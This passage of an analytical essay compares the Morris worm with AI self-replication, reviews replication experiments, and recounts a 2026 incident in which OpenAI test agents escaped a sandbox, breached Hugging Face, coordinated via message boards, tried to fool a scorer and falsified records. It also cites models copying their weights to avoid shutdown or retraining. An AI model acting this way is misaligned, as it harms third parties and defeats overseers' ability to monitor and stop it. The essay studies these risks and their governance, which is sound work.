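Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect these signs, but they doubt that many would in time. Organizations that work with AI routinely move large models, and the agents varied their methods. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which would look much like an ordinary download. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the security company Mandiant puts the median time to detect an intruder at 10 days. That comparison probably exaggerates the agents' advantage, because the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, including ones that are harder to notice. An organization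 that does not normally run AI models has good reason to investigate a 119-gigabyte transfer. The objection that defenders would detect the copying is therefore strong for ordinary companies and weaker for the AI laboratories and cloud providers that own most of the suitable machines.

### Copying that nobody asked for

A few experiments tested whether an agent would copy itself without being told to. In one, Pan and colleagues gave a Qwen agent a notice saying its system would be shut down permanently and replaced by a new version. They asked it to analyze the notice and try to keep the system running through the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine.

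Pan and colleagues describe this as copying without explicit instructions, which is true only in a narrow sense. They had asked the agent to keep the system running, and making a second copy was one way to do that. The notice also gave the system's self-replication risk as the reason for the shutdown, which may have suggested the idea of copying. They report a single trial. In the 2024 paper, the agent that avoided shutdown by copying itself was following code the researchers had added, which told it to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived.

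Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models a more ordinary job: managing an online service that ran as several copies on a cluster of computers working together. When too many requests arrived, each model had to bring response times back down, normally by adding copies. The researchers did not mention copying in the task. They counted how often each model added more copies than the job required.

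Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 added only the 20 copies needed, while an older Qwen model added 66 and exceeded the requirement in every trial. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

Calling this self-replication overstates what happened. The paper defines self-replication as an agent copying its weights and software to other machines without supervision, but in this task the agent only changed a setting, which its job authorized it to do, and the cluster's own software added the copies. Even the Qwen model with 66 copies added fewer than five unnecessary ones per trial, and those copies did not copy themselves. The test shows that an agent can misjudge how many copies a task needs, which is closer to Morris's mistake than to an attempt to escape.

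In a variation, the researchers also told the agents not to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added no copies in any trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 still added them in all ten. The instructions conflicted because the agent could not fix the service without using more resources. Each model followed only one of them, which is a reason not to rely on a written prohibition to limit copying.

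Air and colleagues cite two other experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights. In one, several advanced models sometimes did so after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. These experiments are better evidence of unrequested copying than the Fudan upgrade test because they involved many more trials and the second included a control condition. But the researchers set up situations where copying would help the model avoid a change. Moving the weights is also only one part of starting a working copy.

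These tests don't measure how often agents copy themselves in ordinary use. If an agent copied itself unasked in one of every 10,000 tasks, ten trials would have about a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, but it would happen about 100 times a day at a company that ran a million tasks a day. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to examine a very large number of ordinary tasks in which the agent could copy itself but had no need to.

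The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 advanced AI systems over two years and reported no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests mainly measured what models could do when asked. The findings cover only models released up to October 2025, before the incidents on real networks in 2026.

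## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the computers of real companies, which gave people a new comparison with the Morris worm. An agent that breaks into a computer has acted outside its limits but may not have spread anything. Even if its code or discoveries spread, it has replicated only if it also starts a new working copy of its model. The evidence comes from incident reports, mostly written by the companies that ran the agents.

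### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July breach that Rob Joyce called the most consequential hack since the worm. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report about the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

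OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used that way. ExploitGym's developers estimate the share at 30 to 40 percent, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without Internet access. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

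The agents reached the Internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, then entered Hugging Face using keys people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the internal service, where they had found they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its network, and downloaded four private code repositories.

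### What the agents were after

The first explanation was that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for them, and OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to find or steal the answers.

Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' written reasoning that, within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how it worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, and according to the investigators, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting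 the flags they had calculated.

The two explanations overlap. An AI classifier labeled 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, marking 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Their account of the motive is still better supported than the July one because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

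The transcripts contradict Fortune's statement that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the scope of its task, then continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing the same. Another refused to take part. A third asked the message board whether to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into helping. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

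### Where the 1,200 agents came from

Neither report describes an agent moving its model's weights to another machine or starting a copy of its model there. OpenAI launched the agents for its own tests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she found "1200 completely separate agents". Before the investigation, she had thought several of them might have come from one original agent.

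The message board's growth also suggests recruitment rather than self-copying. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. A program that went from one copy to 53 in three hours and kept multiplying at that rate would have had about 2,800 copies after six. More agents joined when OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. A message could draw in an agent that was already running but could not create a new one.

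OpenAI started both agents in an exchange that looks a little like reproduction. The agent that started the main board was running out of its computing budget when a second agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which called it "my predecessor" and then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Some OpenAI models can also start a few helper agents when the company gives them a tool for it, but that feature is authorized and does not explain the 1,200.

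Agents passed on keys, attack methods and working programs without permission, and others tested and improved them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in. As with a prompt worm, text from one agent changed what others did. But a prompt worm makes the agents that read it pass on the same text, while these agents mostly wrote their own messages and chose what to share.

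The closest thing to a conventional worm was a small program that let agents send commands to Hugging Face's workers. OpenAI describes agents installing the program but does not describe it finding new machines by itself, so it was not a worm by Spafford's definition. In a separate attempt, an agent replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's internal service so that other test machines might load its code. OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did.

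It is not certain that the agents never copied themselves. Wijk and colleagues used AI to search the transcripts for 12 types of behavior, including attacks on other targets, deceiving people and tampering with records. None of the searches targeted self-copying, although the search for attacks would probably have found an agent setting up its model on a hacked machine. Their evidence also ends on 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which may have brought them closer to the weights than anything they did at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no theft of weights, but the outside investigators did not examine that episode.

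### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents first reached the Internet during these tests on 8 July and first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since 12 May. The table lists the main signs OpenAI had before it made the connection.

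| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the Internet | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and allowed tests to resume on 7 July |
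| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the internal service | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had found Hugging Face keys among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already canceled some while dealing with the breach.

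Rebuilding the service in early July erased the old message board, but agents had a new one within two days. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in unapproved ways. The company thinks this training, which the rebuild did not undo, probably made agents think of communicating this way more readily during the test.

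OpenAI now monitors agents' written reasoning more widely. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company built this version knowing what to look for.

### What ended the attack

Most of the attack stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned a shared deadline. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

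The access that the agents had gained outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the internal service and used them to regain administrator control. These files were enough to do this without a surviving copy of any earlier agent.

OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them, because their models ran on its own systems. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. Although OpenAI controlled all the machines, it needed ten days after the alert of 19 July to find every running version.

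### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also broken out of tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, made a malicious package for PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

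The incident involved both unintended action and unintended spread. Reaching 15 systems does not show that the package copied itself, because people or automated tools can install a package from the library on any number of systems. The package was also separate from Mythos 5, the model that wrote it. If Mythos 5 had stopped running, the package could have stayed on those systems, but it could not have restarted the model without the model's weights or a connection to a running copy.

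Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Although people sometimes discuss these tests alongside the breach, they should not be counted as further spread of the July attack.

People worried that Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, would spread prompt worms. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer and accounts. Repeated posts alone would not prove that a prompt worm had spread there, because agents may repeat text when their owners ask them to or imitate what is popular. Researchers would need to show that reading the text made agents repost it, and even that would not mean a model had copied itself.

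### A new kind of event or a failure of oversight

OpenAI calls the July breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Cotra writes that, compared with the typical cheating by AI agents that had been publicly documented six months earlier, the breach feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

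Cotra's best evidence is that the agents cooperated. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might help other agents. Agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and did so in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications investigators found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but Cotra points out that the same methods could mislead people.

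The percentage is harder to defend. Cotra does not say how she measures the distance to a takeover, and the agents never achieved their much smaller goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A hidden operation would also have to keep models running without the company's knowledge, which no agent is known to have done in July. Cotra argues that the agents' willingness to cooperate and deceive is increasing along with their abilities, so it is only limited reassurance that no such operation occurred in July.

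Others attribute the breach mainly to poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signals the company failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues similarly. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to the Internet or to one another.

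OpenAI says it gave the agents controlled access to software packages because they needed them for their work. But after the breach it removed the internal service from the test environment, which suggests that a stricter arrangement was possible. The company had also known since 5 July that someone had taken control of the service, and it restarted the tests two days later. Complete isolation would have prevented both the message board and the breach.

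Isolation cannot fully solve the problem, because companies sell agents to do work that requires the Internet. When a task turns out to be impossible, those agents' behavior will depend on their training and on whatever safeguards remain. OpenAI reports that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when it repeated the test with the instructions and software of its public products. This is evidence that the July behavior is not typical of agents in ordinary use. But the result comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and even a very low rate can produce incidents if companies run enough agents.

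OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The security failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why hundreds of agents joined an attack that they often described in their reasoning as outside their task.

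### What outsiders could check

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for the outside investigation, and it could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators were not asked to examine how the behavior arose in training or how well the company had responded. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their judgment calls reflected a concern that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions.

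On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. On the third, they received about 1,200, some of which they already had. They discovered that agents had falsified records only after getting this additional data. To test the larger collection, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent responsible for each. They found the agent for 99 of them, although in a few cases they could not find the exact action.

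The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case its summary played down a plainly deceptive act. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

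A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought OpenAI should not get credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR itself has asked for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months, and would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and test whether a company's planned fixes would work.

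Better investigations would still cover only the incidents that somebody notices. On 26 May, during unrelated work at OpenAI, agents used exposed keys to set up two programs on Hugging Face's public site that relayed the agents' traffic to the Internet. OpenAI disclosed the episode only after the July breach led it to search its records, and it has found no connection between the two. Other companies may have logs of similar episodes that nobody has had a reason to read.

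## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The Morris worm can support a conclusion about AI only if the AI system shares what caused the same result in 1988. Someone who argues that a program can do serious damage without a malicious author needs an AI case in which nobody wanted the damage. The worm's small size and the limited range of computers it ran on don't affect this argument. Someone who argues that AI copies would multiply has to show that they would reach new hosts often, get into many of them and stay until somebody removed them. The worm multiplied because its copies did all three, and a large enough change in any of these would have stopped the growth.

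How well the comparison holds also depends on the AI system. The July breach of Hugging Face happened on real networks, but neither published report describes an agent copying itself. The known examples of AI-driven worms and self-replicating agents come from experiments.

### Damage that nobody wanted

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier compares AI agents to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want. He argues that people can never specify a goal completely, so a company that forbids stealing the test answers will leave some other unwanted method open. One similarity with 1988 is that Morris wanted his worm to spread widely and quietly and OpenAI wanted test results, but there is little sign that either wanted the damage that followed.

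Some experts think this excuses people too easily. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, quotes the view that the July breach was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to turn off the safeguards. That is a fair point about fault, but people can be at fault for damage they did not want, as Morris was.

The comparison is weaker on how the damage came about. The worm carried out fixed instructions whose combined effect Morris had misjudged. Schneier attributes the July incident to the model not understanding the difference between solving the test and stealing the solution. He wrote this before the outside investigators published the agents' reasoning, which shows that some agents recognized the attack as outside their task. A clearer instruction might not have stopped those agents.

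### One mistake in every copy

Morris's faulty check did so much harm because every copy carried it. AI copies could inherit mistakes in the same way. In Air and colleagues' four-machine chain, each new copy received the original prompt along with the weights, so a badly worded prompt would have reached every machine. Agents can also fail together even if none was copied from another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models unsafe behavior as an epidemic, notes that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. The agents in July had mostly been through the same training, and most of those active on the message board joined the attack.

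Unlike copies of the Morris worm, agents can notice a mistake and stop repeating it. One agent in July refused to take part, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code. This makes errors less uniform but not necessarily less harmful, because a copy that rewrites itself to get past an obstacle could also remove a limit its author had put in the code. The comparison holds for AI systems that copy themselves, but in July there were many agents because OpenAI launched them.

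### No way to call the copies back

Morris could not recall his worm, and AI copies running on strangers' machines would also be hard to recall. Air and colleagues point out that each copy would carry its own weights, so somebody would have to disable every one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once such copies are spread across many organizations, no party has the authority to shut them all down.

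This does not apply to agents whose model stays on its owner's servers. OpenAI could stop its July agents, although it needed ten days to find every running version, which suggests it had not rehearsed a complete shutdown. The Xerox researchers' stop message worked because they had built it before they needed it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists limits a company can also set in advance, including caps on the number of agents, their resources and total spending, but a spending cap has no effect on an agent that has moved to a stolen server.

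### What attackers and defenders share

In 1988 many hosts ran the same Berkeley software and were open to the same attacks. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) says large worms became rarer partly because the Internet became less uniform. He also cites faster patching, better detection, and the fact that a valuable flaw came to be worth more for espionage or crime than for an easily detected worm. An AI-driven worm depends less on uniformity because it can work out a different attack for each host. Prompt worms still depend on a shared weakness in the language models.

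The people fighting the Morris worm needed the network they were defending, and they lost time when mail stopped. Hugging Face, according to Schneier, could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyze the attack because both companies restrict cybersecurity work, so it used GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Losing a preferred tool is less serious than losing contact with everyone else. The case supports arranging tools and contacts before an attack. It gives weaker support to Schneier's proposal that the US government promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities, since he says the same abilities help attackers.

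### An attacker that can change its method

Repairs to a few programs did much to end the 1988 outbreak. An AI-driven worm can try another flaw when one is closed, so the 1988 outbreak is a poor guide to whether a single round of patches would end such a worm.

Some of the best defenses in 1988, such as renaming the compiler, removed something the worm needed instead of repairing the flaws it used. An AI-driven worm also needs certain things however it gets in, such as a path to the next machine and access to a model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* therefore recommends dividing networks into isolated parts and checking that every connection is authorized. The Toronto researchers also suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker arrives. Their test network had none of these defenses, so it is unknown how well they would work.

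Patching did not fully stop worms with fixed code either. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread worldwide through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

### Copying as a means to something else

The worm copied itself because Morris wrote it to. An agent that nobody told to copy itself would have to do so as a means to some other goal. Air and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, argue that training agents for long tasks could encourage this, because an agent is more likely to finish if it keeps running and controls more resources. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a related reason an agent might start running without permission inside an AI company. Companies reward models for solving problems, or for convincing people that they have, and extra computing power could help with either.

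Researchers can test whether AI agents copy themselves without being asked by putting them in situations where copying would be useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shrinks it, and agents that face termination.

The July breach is modest evidence that agents do not readily copy themselves. Some were running out of computing budget, many had access to outside machines, and most were trying hard to get a result. Instead of copying themselves, they passed notes and programs to agents that OpenAI had already started, which was easier than moving a model. An agent that can recruit others has less reason to copy itself. The worm is not evidence either way, because it was programmed to copy itself.

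### Rogue replication and its sceptics

METR named this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. Its threat model, as Air and colleagues summarize it, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI companies included similar concerns in their safety policies but later gave them less weight. Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay model releases. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose sharply between 2023 and 2025, so these policy changes are not evidence that the danger had fallen.

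In October 2024, Rohlf judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He thought that no existing model could exploit remote systems in real time, and that agents could not study those systems closely enough to find their flaws. The tests and breaches of 2026 have made that part of his argument outdated. He was right that escape from a sandbox, the isolated environment where a company runs an agent, was the more immediate concern, because an agent can examine a sandbox from the inside.

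His point about hardware has held up better. The Morris worm could run fully on any host it infected, whereas most computers cannot run a capable language model. The Toronto worm partly avoids this problem by letting small machines send their prompts to infected machines with GPUs. This lets it spread to more machines, but removing the few with GPUs would leave all the other copies without a model.

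In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues respond to the objections about cost and control. They describe agents that earn money, rent computers and start copies of themselves, and they think such agents are possible in the near term but do not yet fully exist. To the objection that cloud companies and governments would stop them, they reply that central control affects how common such agents become, not whether they exist, and that even a few could do harm. This may be true, but harm from a few agents would be unlike the damage in 1988, which came from the number of copies.

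### The growth condition for AI copies

Copies of the Morris worm accumulated when they produced lasting new copies faster than copies were removed. The same condition applies to AI systems that copy themselves, although different factors determine the rates of copying and removal.

The number of attempts an AI copy can make depends mainly on how long it takes to find targets. In the Palisade tests, setting up a copy took no more than an hour, but outside the laboratory an agent would first have to find a suitable machine. If the search takes ten hours, the attempt takes one more, and a third of attempts succeed, each copy makes a new one about every 33 hours. If the search takes 100 hours, the interval is almost 13 days, and copies that lasted ten days on average would die out. Nobody has measured the search time, so laboratory success rates alone cannot show whether copies would multiply.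 *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about its own threshold for spread, which people must estimate for each deployment rather than take from a benchmark.

Running cost hardly mattered to the Morris worm because other people owned the computers. An AI-driven worm that steals computing power has the same advantage. An agent that rents its hardware has to satisfy a second condition, which Qu and colleagues write as

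expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, the processor that ran their smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The two H100 processors that their largest Qwen model needed would cost $840 to $1,344 a week. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the lowest A100 price, that agent would have $32 left each week and would need more than five weeks to save the first week's rent for a copy. At the highest A100 price, it would lose $136 a week and soon stop running.

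One large payment could change this. Rohlf, although a sceptic, expected legitimate work to cover an agent's running costs and noted that a reward for reporting a software flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars. Even $10,000 would rent an A100 for about seven months at the higher price. But agents also have to complete paid work reliably. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent finished 2.5 percent of freelance projects to an acceptable standard, though newer models may do much better.

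Removal also works differently. Shutting down a host ended every copy of the Morris worm on it, and it also ends an AI copy unless that copy has arranged a replacement. A copy on a rented server also stops when it cannot pay, and a cloud company can close its account. Qu and colleagues reduce this to a race in which a line of agents persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. The Morris worm grew under the same condition, and this is where the comparison holds most exactly.

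### When a larger group succeeds more often

The formula for the Morris worm assumes that extra copies do not make each attempt more likely to succeed. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers AI agents that work together, so that each attempt is more likely to succeed in a larger group. A small group might then shrink while a larger group of the same agents grows. Ecologists see this pattern in animals that survive better in groups and call it the strong Allee effect.

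In their model, a group grows if its success rate is above a break-even rate, which is the share of agents lost during one attempt divided by the number that each member adds after a success. Suppose researchers have tested a group of size S and measured a success rate of p, and the break-even rate is r. The critical size is

S × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − r)]^(1/β)

β measures how much collaboration helps. Each time the group doubles, the chance of failure falls to 2^(−β) of its previous value. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 percent and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463, so a test of 16 agents would not reveal the danger.

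The critical size is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the critical size to about 86, while reducing β to 0.02 raises it to about 5,800. Nobody has measured β for agents trying to add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. They want companies to increase group sizes gradually in controlled tests, and they do not claim that any current group is near the critical size.

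The model depends heavily on the assumption that when a joint attempt succeeds, the number of agents added is proportional to the size of the group. This makes sense if a stolen key opens a large supply of computers that every agent can use. If each success opened only one server, the number of agents added would be capped while losses kept rising with the size of the group, so growth would level off. The model also keeps the chance of removal constant, although a larger group may be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge both limits. They also count recruiting an agent that is already running as growth, so their theory covers events like the July breach as well as AI self-replication.

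### A replicator that stays quiet

People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded computers, so a replicator that kept to one copy per host and worked slowly might last longer. The Toronto worm already avoids reinfection. Some AI break-ins have also gone unnoticed. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity themselves.

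However, a copy that stays quiet by making half as many attempts to spread produces half as many new copies, so caution helps it multiply only if it more than halves the rate at which copies are removed. Running a large model also takes power and processor time that an owner may notice. Defenders still cannot count on a design mistake like the worm's to reveal an AI replicator.

### Whether the Morris ruling reaches an AI developer

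The Morris ruling requires intent to enter a computer but not intent to damage it, so it fits someone who deliberately releases an AI-driven worm. That person would have intended the break-ins even if the model chose the targets and they did not expect the damage.

The comparison with Morris fits a developer much less well if its agent breaks into a system without being told to. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

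Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be exposed to a charge under the current offense of recklessly causing damage if it deliberately disabled safeguards while keeping a connection to outside networks. But that offense, too, requires intentional access. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. A company that kept running agents after learning that they were breaking into other organizations would be much closer to meeting that standard.

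A court would also have to decide who had accessed Hugging Face in July. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a dispute over an agent from the AI company Perplexity that acted for customers on Amazon's website. The appeals court held that the customer who gave the agent its task, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. OpenAI could not use this reasoning to blame a customer, because it had both built the agents and given them their task. But the cases also differ because Perplexity's customers had asked for access to Amazon, while OpenAI's task did not call for entering Hugging Face.

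Civil claims are more promising. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would automatically be liable if an employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, however carefully it had trained that person. An AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a plaintiff has to show that people at the company were negligent. That is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires. Weil would make developers liable even without negligence, as the law does for people who keep wild animals. Calo thinks later plaintiffs will find it easier to show that a breakout was foreseeable, now that one has happened.

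Hugging Face's head said in July that the company would not sue for now, but a nonprofit has. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in California in a complaint dated 29 September. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The state's hacking law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to do so. The nonprofit also relies on a newer California law that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, which Scarcella and Merken identify as Assembly Bill 316 in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Even with that defense removed, the nonprofit must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

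*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may have no clear answer to those questions. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, says that prosecutors had filed no charges by 13 October and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to cover "AI agent operators". The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of an offense of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. Because the offense would be the release itself, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended a particular break-in.

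### Whether CERT is a model for AI incidents

The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that CERT was meant to close information gaps like the one at Hugging Face, which learned who had attacked it only after OpenAI came forward. A shared emergency center might have helped in July, but it would have saved at most the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and when OpenAI discovered its own role. The longer delay was inside OpenAI, which had missed warning signs since May.

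Every infected site in 1988 had a copy of the worm to study, and most had good reason to share what they learned. In July 2026, OpenAI held the transcripts, the internal logs and one of the models, and it now faces a lawsuit over what happened. If reporting were voluntary, a center set up to investigate such incidents would learn least when a company had the most to lose, so it would need the power to demand records, or a law requiring companies to report. Either would be consistent with the essay's warning against banning whole categories of experiment, because a company can report an incident without giving up the experiment.

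CERT is a better model for responding to AI copies on many organizations' machines. Somebody would have to find the machines' owners, tell them what to look for and get cloud companies to act together. CERT's staff did similar work by telephone. A center for AI incidents, like CERT, could advise owners but not make them act. CERT's network took years to build, which is a good reason to start building one for AI before it is needed.

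### The verdict on each point

| Point of comparison | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without malice | Holds | There is little evidence that Morris or OpenAI wanted the damage |
| One mistake in every copy | Holds for AI systems that copy themselves | Copies in the Palisade chain inherited the weights and the prompt; in July, OpenAI launched the agents itself |
| No way to recall copies | Holds on other people's machines, fails on the developer's own | Each Palisade copy ran independently; OpenAI could shut down its agents |
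| Shared software | Holds for prompt worms, mostly fails for AI-driven worms | The Toronto worm attacked different systems through different flaws |
| Defenders depend on what is under attack | Weak | Hugging Face lost access to some tools but found a substitute |
| Patches end the outbreak | Fails, though broader defenses may still work | The Toronto worm used newly published flaws, but nobody tested it against strong defenses |
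| Copying is part of the design | Fails for agents that nobody told to copy themselves | Tests prompted most known cases, and neither July report describes one |
| Any infected host can run the whole program | Fails, but smaller models reduce the difference | Useful models need GPUs, which most hosts lack |
| Overload reveals the copies | Fails | The Toronto worm avoids reinfection, and two organizations missed break-ins by Anthropic's models |
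| The growth condition | Holds as a method, but nobody knows the result | Researchers have measured success rates, but not search time or removal outside the laboratory |
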